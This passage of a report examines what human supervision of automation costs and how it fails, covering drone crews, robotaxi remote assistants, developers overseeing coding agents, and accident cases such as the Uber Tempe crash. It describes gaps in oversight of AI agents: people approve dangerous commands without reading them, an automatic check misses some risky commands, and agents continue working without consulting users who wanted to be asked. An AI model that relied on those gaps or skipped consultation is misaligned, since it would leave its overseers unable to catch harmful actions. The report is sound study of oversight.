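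The people who remained worked more. Larry Spencer, then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that drone crews were flying three times as many hours as their counterparts in crewed aircraft, a level he called "unsustainable". Robert Otto, who ran Air Force intelligence and surveillance, described six-day weeks in the same magazine and wanted to cut patrols from 65 to 60 for a year or two.

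GAO held 14 focus groups with 105 pilots and sensor operators at three bases. Participants in 12 groups said it was hard to get enough sleep, and participants in 13 said shift work had harmed their family or social life. One participant described an internal survey in which people on long runs of night shifts slept three to four hours and then flew for eight to twelve. Participants in 13 groups also said seeing or causing violence had a negative psychological effect.

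GAO warns that these findings do not represent all drone crews. They are also counts of groups in which people raised a problem, so they do not show what share of the crews had it. Without a comparison group, the effects of supervising a drone cannot be separated from those of night work or combat. However, GAO also summarises a 2011 study with similar findings, by Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas at the Air Force's school of aerospace medicine. In that study, the stressors that crews named most often included long hours, too few staff, frequent shift changes, remote bases and badly designed workstations.

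Changing shifts less often could reduce some of these problems without new hires. Crews changed shifts every five to eight weeks, but specialists at one base told GAO that three to four months on a shift would give the body time to adjust. The Air Force had adopted a goal of four to six months in 2015, but none of the squadrons GAO visited met it.

Fatigue is also hard to monitor. Crew members must rest before flying and report when they have not, but health officials at one base said many do not report this accurately. Participants in one group agreed, explaining that they did not want to leave their work to colleagues.

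Staff shortages can also lead to further shortages. In September 2019, the Air Force's largest Reaper school had filled 110 of its 147 pilot instructor posts and 82 of its 141 sensor operator instructor posts. The remaining instructors had more work, which a training official said might cause some of them to leave too. To cope, the school suspended about 15% of the training.

### Advising a driverless car and driving it

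A remote assistant can help a driverless taxi when its software cannot determine what to do. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they organise this work. Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator, gave the fullest answer. According to its letter to Markey (2026), its assistants do not watch the cars. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its path, it sends a request to a pool of assistants. One of them answers, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool.

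The car's software decides whether to follow a human assistant's advice. This reverses levels 4 and 5 of Sheridan's scale, where the computer recommends and the person decides. May Mobility's assistants can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes outside its normal limits, which is closer to level 5, but the software can still reject or delay it afterwards.

Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating a car from a distance. As a last resort, Tesla's operators can take over a car moving at 2 miles per hour or less and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, to move it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool that makes a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles per hour to leave a traffic lane, but had never used it outside training.

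The difference matters for cost because a remote driver must attend to one car constantly, so the fan-out is 1 while they are driving. An assistant who answers short requests can serve many cars. Signal delay also matters more for remote driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that no research or federal standard sets a limit on delay for remote advice.

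The engineer Phil Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the industry makes too much of the distinction between remote driving and remote assistance. In his view, all robotaxis have remote drivers, and what matters is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together. One case supports this concern. Markey's office reports that federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The assistant did not touch the controls, and the software did not reject the bad advice.

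Waymo's cars call for help themselves, so assistants don't have to watch them, and the cars don't wait unnoticed as the drones did in the simulations. But this also means that no assistant is watching for problems that a car's software fails to recognise.

### How often cars need help

All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Waymo said requests per mile had fallen and its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This suggests that its cars got better at passing obstacles, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

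The companies disclosed more about signal delay. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Markey's office found averages from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies that answered. But a car also has to wait for an assistant to become free, look at the scene and decide. Waymo puts the average for the whole process at "a matter of seconds" and gives no figure for the longest waits, which are the most likely to leave a car blocking a road.

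Cruise, a General Motors company, stopped its driverless service after a crash in October 2023. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that November that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. By the basic fan-out formula, one assistant could then serve 25 to 50 cars. Cruise told CNBC that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, which left spare capacity, in line with queueing theory. At 4%, an assistant with that many cars would be busy 60% to 80% of the time.

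### Cars and wages per assistant

Waymo also declined to give its ratio of assistants to vehicles, but its letter contains enough information to estimate one. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and over 3,000 cars, which drove more than 4 million miles a week without a driver. Waymo (2026) confirms in a blog post that the 70 include the American team that deals with collisions and emergencies.

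Dividing 3,000 by 70 gives 43 cars per assistant, but this includes cars that are parked, charging or being cleaned. The next table gives an estimate of how many are driving.

| Quantity | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cars owned per assistant on duty | 43 | Published figures |
| Miles driven per hour, all cars | 23,800 | Published figures, averaged over the week |
| Cars driving at once, on average | 1,590 | Assumes an average speed of 15 miles per hour |
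| Cars driving per assistant, on average | 23 | Follows from the row above |
| Cars driving in the busiest hour | 2,380 | Assumes 1.5 times the average |
| Assistants at their desks | 59 | Assumes that the 70 include people on breaks, and that breaks take up as much of a shift as at May Mobility |
| Cars per assistant in the busiest hour | 40 | Follows from the two rows above |
| Assistants employed | 346 | Assumes 34 hours on duty per person each week |

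The average of 23 depends on the assumed speed. It would be 34 at 10 miles per hour and 17 at 20. The busiest-hour figure would be lower if Waymo puts more people on duty at those times. Its shifts overlap by an hour in the early afternoon and at night.

Waymo's letter does not state what assistants earn. About half of them work in the Philippines, where wages are much lower than in the United States. If assistants cost an average of $25 per paid hour, and are paid for 40 hours for every 34 on duty, they cost about $2,060 an hour in total. That is $1.30 for each hour a car spends driving, or about 9 cents a mile. At an average of $10 per paid hour, the cost would be about $0.50 per driving hour, and at $40 it would be about $2.10.

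Staffing ratios are a poor guide to how often cars need help. On the same figures, each Waymo assistant on duty covers 340 miles of driving per hour. If a request took 30 seconds and assistants were busy 70% of the time, each could answer 84 requests an hour, or about one for every four miles driven. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise's workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Waymo could have handled a similar rate with 70 people, but its cars may need help far less often.

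### Cleaners, mechanics and firefighters

Waymo describes its remote assistants as "a relatively small portion of the staff" supporting its fleet. It also relies on mechanics, electricians, security guards, test drivers and people who prepare the cars for passengers. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a depot worker whose job includes removing human faeces from the cars. A taxi driver would do much of this work between fares, so a fair comparison with an ordinary taxi has to count the people who do it for driverless cars.

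Waymo does not give a staffing total. The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. If Waymo had the same ratio and each worker had 40 paid hours a week, it would pay for about 0.67 hours of work for every hour a car spends driving. Its remote assistants account for only about 0.05 of those hours. At $25 an hour, all the work would cost about $17 per driving hour, compared with $1.30 for the remote assistants alone. Counting only the remote assistants would leave out more than nine tenths of the labour.

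Most of the extra work is maintenance rather than supervision, but roadside work involves both. If Motional's assistants cannot resolve a problem remotely, the company may send someone to the car. Tesla avoids some such trips by driving cars remotely. Suppose a technician needs 40 minutes to reach a stuck car and return, while a remote operator can move it in three. Remote driving then saves 37 minutes of labour and clears the road sooner, but the company takes on the risk of driving over a delayed video link.

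Some of the labour falls on people the companies do not pay. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger who fell asleep on the way home from a party in Los Angeles and woke to find firefighters opening the door. A human driver could have woken him. The city pays for the firefighters' time, which does not appear in the robotaxi company's staffing records.

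At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human-Automation Interaction Considerations for Unmanned Aerial System Integration* (2018), Cummings said that businesses see automation as a way to cut costs but do not consider the people they will need to keep the robots running.

### Reasons for a low staffing ratio

Regulation can set the ratio as much as technology does. Under the FAA's general rules for small drones, a remote pilot may be in charge of only one aircraft at a time unless the agency waives the limit. A delivery company's ratio may therefore improve because the regulator has allowed each pilot to oversee more drones, even if the drones are the same. The permitted number is a maximum, so a pilot approved for ten drones may have only three in the air on a quiet afternoon.

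Two companies with the same ratio may also be supervising very different operations. A car on wide suburban roads in dry weather will probably need less help than an equally capable car in a crowded city centre. Aurora's assistants support trucks, which can pull off the road if nobody answers, so a long wait delays a delivery. A robotaxi that stops in traffic to wait for help may block an ambulance.

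A company can also reach a low ratio of assistants to vehicles by making its vehicles wait. Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are, and when they have too much to do, it can call in more assistants or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Both responses cost money, in wages or in lost fares. A competitor that did neither would have more cars per assistant and look more efficient, but its cars would wait longer for answers.

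## Field studies of people supervising AI agents

Robotaxi companies hire people specifically to supervise, so their staffing gives some idea of the cost. AI agents seldom have dedicated supervisors. The person who gives an agent a task usually supervises it between other work and rarely records the hours. Researchers have therefore watched people work with agents, analysed usage logs and timed tasks. Most of this research is on software developers, who were early and heavy users of agents.

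A developer gives a coding agent a goal in ordinary language, such as adding a delete button to a website. The agent reads the code, edits files, runs commands and tests the result, and the developer then reviews the work. This is supervisory control in the strict sense, because the agent uses feedback, such as a failed test, to correct itself. Unlike the operator who taught the nut-removing arm every step of its routine, the developer leaves much of the method to the agent, and so has to check the agent's choices as well as its execution.

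Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works in each turn, from the user's instruction until the agent stops. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. In October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. Few people who start a turn that long will watch all of it.

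### From five roles to seven stages

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) examined how well Sheridan's five roles describe the work of supervising coding agents. The team, most of whom work at the Korean university KAIST, recorded 19 developers who regularly used coding agents and had 3 to 26 years of experience. Each session lasted about 90 minutes. After a short interview, the developer spent up to 40 minutes on a task from their own project while sharing their screen and thinking aloud. One fixed bugs in a trading system, and another built a website that analyses chess mistakes.

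The researchers then explained Sheridan's framework and asked each developer to draw a diagram of how they supervised their agents, telling them they didn't have to follow Sheridan's stages. They built a draft framework from the first eight sessions and checked it against each of the other eleven. They removed one stage and added one loop, which left seven stages.

| Stage | What the developer does | Relation to Sheridan's roles |
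|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes down the goal, the limits and what counts as success | Planning, plus the first round of instructing |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as they appear | Monitoring |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Split off from monitoring |
| Review | Reads the finished code, runs tests and tries out the new feature | Split off from monitoring |
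| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Instructing after an intervention |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction by hand | Intervening |
| Update assets | Adds lessons to files that the agent will use in later tasks | Learning |

Planning and the first round of instructing became a single step because the agent can act directly on a plan in ordinary language. One participant said that "the planning itself was the teaching". Brooks, by contrast, had to turn a plan for the arm into a list of commands. Developers often revised a plan several times with the agent's help before letting the agent start.

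During a run, developers alternated between monitoring and waiting. If they saw a fundamental problem, they stopped the agent and returned to planning. Otherwise they reviewed the result when it finished. Teaching the agent led to another run and review, while a manual fix led straight back to review.

In this framework the person waits for the machine, which is the reverse of the fan-out models. While waiting, one participant planned and started other tasks, and another sometimes watched YouTube. Both could leave the agent alone for a while, but only the first used that time to supervise more work.

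The separate review stage can add to the work of supervision because the developer may find an early mistake only after the agent has built a lot on it, whereas someone watching the undersea arm can stop it as soon as it slips.

Nineteen people are enough to identify common activities. A random sample of 19 would miss an activity that one in five developers performed only about 1% of the time, and one that one in ten performed about 14% of the time. But the sample was not random, and it can't show what share of developers work in a particular way or how many minutes each stage takes. Showing participants Sheridan's framework first may also have influenced how they divided up their work, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Being filmed may have made people watch their agents more closely than usual, and a 40-minute task can't include runs that last for hours.

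### Three ways of shifting the effort

Park and colleagues then applied the framework to 102 Reddit discussions, with 12,912 comments, from three developer forums. They found three ways developers tried to reduce or move the work of supervision.

Some developers put more effort into planning. One wrote a "change contract" for each task, which listed the files the agent could edit, what it must not touch and the expected behaviour. Others had two AI models criticise each other's plans until they agreed. Developers said detailed plans reduced later corrections, and some described agents that could run for days without interruption.

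Others passed supervision to more agents or to simple programs. Some developers had one company's model review code written by another company's model because they thought the two would have different blind spots. One used a script that ran the most relevant test after every edit and immediately reported failures to the agent. Another built a relay between two agents and set it to freeze and alert the developer if anything unusual happened.

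The third strategy was to make repeated corrections reusable. One developer kept a file of the agent's mistakes for the agent to consult, and another, tired of writing the same review comments, built an automatic check for them. As with the arm's command list, this is worth the effort only if the same situation comes up often enough.

Developers also kept some work for themselves. A small edit could take longer to describe than to make. Some wrote difficult parts by hand to preserve their understanding of the code. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 12 also worried about losing their understanding of their own code and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. Bainbridge had a similar concern about plant operators.

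In the first 30 discussions that Park and colleagues coded, a third of the 1,114 relevant excerpts were about review and only 7% were about monitoring. This suggests that review preoccupies people more, though they may write most about whatever annoys them. The researchers also chose the discussions that a language model rated richest in remarks about supervision, so the participants were probably unusually interested in it. Participants' reports that a strategy works are not evidence that it does, and Park and colleagues propose testing whether more planning reduces later correction.

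### How often people approve and interrupt

Usage logs record what people do when no researcher is watching. At the time of Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

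The change corresponds to a move from level 5 on Sheridan's scale to about level 7, so some interruptions may replace refusals. An interruption also does not always mean that the user has caught an error. In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or corrections, but 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

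These figures don't establish that people change as they gain experience. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) studied nearly 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newcomers. They pushed back in 45.7% of turns after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A language model classified these replies, so the exact share is uncertain, but they were about ten times as common as interruptions. Counting only interruptions would therefore miss most of the corrections developers make.

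Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked less often than users interrupted, in only about 3% of turns. The studies covered different samples and periods, and either difference could have contributed to the conflicting results. Baumann and colleagues studied early adopters working on public code, while Anthropic studied its users more generally.

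People can intervene less often without neglecting supervision. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Many users would also like to step in less often. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 respondents preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

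### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that comes from repeatedly clicking "approve". This fatigue resembles the complacency seen in laboratory experiments, except that the machine stops for a decision each time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research on permission requests, which found that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly and don't necessarily understand the requests they are shown.

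An agent's requests may be harder to judge than a phone app's request to use the camera. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a coding agent can choose its commands as the task unfolds, and that researchers still know little about how developers assess individual requests. Reviewing the code afterwards can't replace this assessment, because some actions, such as sending a confidential file to an outside server, may leave no trace in the code.

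Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. Approving that many would be sensible if at least 97% of requests were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because plans more often need changes.

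Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. At some point in each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tire.

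An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It caught 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only 6 that it had allowed. Blocking every command that either caught would have stopped 943, raising the detection rate to just 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the automatic check also caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The human check therefore added less than it would have if the two checks' errors had been independent.

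Anthropic was making a case for its own product, and its testers worked in a test environment where a careless approval couldn't damage anything of their own. Developers protecting their company's customer database might read more carefully. The experiment also didn't measure the automatic check's false-alarm rate, because it compared only responses to dangerous commands. Even so, a detection rate this low is a serious problem for anyone who relies on approval requests as the main safeguard.

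If few requests are dangerous, people who read every request also spend a lot of time for each dangerous one they catch. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes five seconds to read. Reading 1,000 takes about 83 minutes, so if people catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, they read for about ten hours per catch.

Anthropic made the automatic check the default for several subscription types that August. It lets routine actions through and blocks those that look risky. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. The user makes fewer decisions but loses the chance to stop a harmful action that the check wrongly allows.

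### Trials that time the work

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the AI evaluation organisation METR. The trial addressed whether an agent saves more time than its supervision takes, which logs of approvals don't show. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. The tools are now well out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

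Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings to measure how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for output, reviewing it and doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

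If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, about 11 of those 119 minutes would go to reviewing and 5 to waiting. Removing both would still leave about 103 minutes, so review and waiting alone don't explain why the tools failed to save time. Some of the remaining time went to failed attempts, since developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes.

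METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but neither result was statistically significant. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason.

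Time was also hard to measure in the trial when developers worked on something else while an agent ran. Suppose a developer spends 5 minutes instructing an agent, 40 minutes on another task while it works, and 15 minutes reviewing the result. The agent's task takes an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. A leverage ratio has to be calculated from the 20 minutes, although the full hour determines when the customer gets the feature.

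In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which participants estimated that AI tools made them three times as fast, at the median, and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR is cautious about the size of these numbers, and its staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Looking back, respondents also believed that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial had different participants, and value differs from speed, but the comparison is another reason not to treat such estimates as measurements.

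Baumann and colleagues' logs record how long sessions took, but not how long developers spent on review. For every 100 lines of code the developer kept, the median session took 5.5 minutes when the developer and the agent both wrote some of the code, and 10.7 minutes when the agent wrote nearly all of it. These times include the agent's work and omit anything the developer did before or after the session, such as reading the code carefully the next morning.

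Short reviews can also save time but let more faults through. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when agents wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote all the code. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly everything and 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share could reflect better code or less scrutiny. The types of project may also have differed, so the logs can't show how many of the weaknesses a longer review would have caught.

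A study outside programming suggests why reviewers may not check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every mark and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that directed their effort, such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously.

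### Oversight before and after the run

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people have to do more of their supervising before an agent starts and after it finishes. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the leader of a research group, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining minor requests. The agent saves little work if the leader approves every action, but if she only looks at general patterns later, she may not notice a breach of confidentiality until it has done harm.

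Baum and colleagues base the argument on Sheridan's five roles: planning and instructing before the run, monitoring and intervening during it, and learning afterwards. Monitoring is even harder to sustain when an agent takes many small steps. The leader should therefore set rules, limits and priorities in advance, and specify when the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards, she inspects its records and improves the instructions for the next run. They present this preparation and review as an addition to intervention during the run, since the stopping conditions determine when she has to step in.

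One objection is that nobody can write instructions for a case they haven't thought of. A participant in Park and colleagues' study said that a plan "cannot capture all of my intent", and that the gaps become visible only at review. Human employees also get incomplete instructions, but they can draw on their training and their knowledge of the organisation, and a manager can question them to check whether they have understood. Baum and colleagues accept that an agent may lack this shared background, so they want the leader to state her broader aims and values as well as specific rules. They also acknowledge that their approach can fail if the specifications are faulty, and that detailed instructions may give only an illusion of control.

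Telling the agent to ask when it is uncertain could cover some unforeseen cases, if the agent recognises its uncertainty. The evidence that agents do this is mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But in Baumann and colleagues' logs, it seldom asked, and users often objected to the result. Asking could not have prevented all of those objections, but the combination of few questions and frequent objections suggests that agents often continue when their users would have wanted to be consulted.

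Inspecting an agent's actions after the run has the same weakness as level 7 on Sheridan's scale, because some actions can't be undone. For example, the research-group leader can't recall a confidential message once someone has read it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The share would be far higher for an agent whose job is to send email.

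The leader could require the agent to get her approval before every irreversible action. She would only need to identify which actions she could not undo, without having to foresee what might go wrong. But with an email agent, she would have to approve nearly every message it sends, and after the first fifty she might stop reading them.

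## Accident investigations in which supervision failed

Staffing records and usage logs show how much supervision people provide, but they seldom show what happens when a supervisor misses something serious. Accident investigators reconstruct these failures from recorders, interviews and tests. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work to find causes, not to assign blame. The BEA does the same for aviation in France.

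### A test driver who looked away

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 44 miles per hour killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber paid an operator to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

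| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
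| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it changed its classification of her, so it never detected that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's training course prepared operators for that.

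Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to act during that second, but she got no alert when it began. If the braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a crash, the car would only sound an alarm and slow gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

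The NTSB called this distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The operator started the stream before the car reached a public road, so a gradual loss of attention during that drive can't explain the distraction. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and those earlier drives may have convinced her that she didn't need to watch the road.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet. This halved the labour for each hour of testing and let Uber run more cars, but it also removed someone who might have seen Herzberg or objected to the operator's phone use. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two operators (Fortune, 2019).

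Uber could have checked on its operators with the cameras inside the cars, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. The company had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, accused Uber's managers of complacency too, because they had dropped the second operator when the tests seemed to be going well. Only the operator was prosecuted over the death. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber in 2019, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

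The case against the operator is simple, since she knew that Uber banned phones. But Uber had good reason to expect that more operators were breaking the rule than it had caught. In the ten months or so before the crash, it had caught 18, even though it checked infrequently and usually only after someone reported a problem.

### A ship off course for a day and a half

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 10:25 the next night, it ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

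According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its speed and compass heading without correcting for drift. The autopilot did not detect the switch and steered by these estimates as if they were satellite positions.

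Wind and sea then pushed the ship off its track by an average of half a mile an hour. The drift lasted about 33.5 hours, according to the times in the ship's automatic log. The NTSB's figure of "more than 34 hours" is closer to the length of the whole trip.

The ship had several safeguards against such an error, and all of them failed.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Warning on the GPS receiver | It was a one-second chirp and two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room, away from the main console |
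| Hourly positions on a paper chart | The officers copied them from the same receiver |
| Alarm for conflicting positions | It compared the receiver's dead reckoning with the autopilot's, and both used the same speed and compass data |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | The officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed |
| Depth alarm | Its setting was zero, as in harbour, instead of the usual three metres |
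| The captain's visits to the bridge | He checked the same chart and an electronic map that used the same GPS data |

The paper chart, the alarm for conflicting positions and the captain's visits all depended on the same faulty information, although they looked like separate checks. The depth alarm and Loran-C were independent of it. At its usual setting, the depth alarm might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning.

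The chief officer testified that he compared Loran-C with the GPS at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because the error was probably well over ten miles by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. A one-minute comparison every hour would have taken the officers about 34 minutes over the voyage.

Bad luck also contributed. At about 6:45 p.m., the chief officer saw a radar target where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, and he did not tell the captain that he had not confirmed it.

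The second officer, who took the next watch, had less excuse. Because the GPS showed the ship on track, he told the captain that he had seen the next buoy when he had not. Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the lanes do not normally see, and later blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

His employer and the equipment makers had made these mistakes more likely. The GPS receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The installer had not connected the receiver to a louder alarm. The cruise line had not bought the manufacturer's training, and the second officer had learned the system on the job in three weeks while doing his other duties. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

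The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course, and the NTSB also criticised both officers' watchkeeping at length. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* is therefore unfair to complain that the NTSB concentrated on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics".

Neither traditional seamanship nor better equipment would fully solve the problem. *On Your Watch* uses the grounding to argue that automation may open new routes to failure without reducing the overall potential for it. Officers who had to find the ship's position themselves would have had less reason to trust a map over the lights outside, but they would also have made errors that GPS normally prevents.

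### A handover at 35,000 feet

Air France Flight 447 was cruising from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. With the captain out of the cockpit, the two copilots had to fly the Airbus A330 by hand.

The aircraft was still in cruise, but the pilots could not rely on its airspeed readings. Its flight computers had also switched to "alternate law", a mode in which they no longer prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

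AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* summarises what the BEA found. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, and before the captain returned, the pilots' inputs took the aircraft outside the range of conditions in which it can fly safely (its flight envelope). A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots neither recognised the stall nor recovered from it. The aircraft went from cruising flight into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, according to AeroSafety World (2012), and all 228 people on board died.

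The takeover time was a few seconds, measured by when the pilots had their hands on the controls, but they never understood the situation well enough to fly safely. They also had to keep the aircraft in the air while they worked out what was wrong.

AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's list of causes, which includes both the blocked probes and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, but neither had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with questionable airspeed readings. They could not have learned this through routine work because the autopilot normally flies at that height, a problem Bainbridge had warned of in 1983.

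The copilots' actions caused the stall, but nobody had taught them the skill they lacked, so the organisations that decided what pilots had to practise share the responsibility.

### A robotaxi that moved before anyone could advise it

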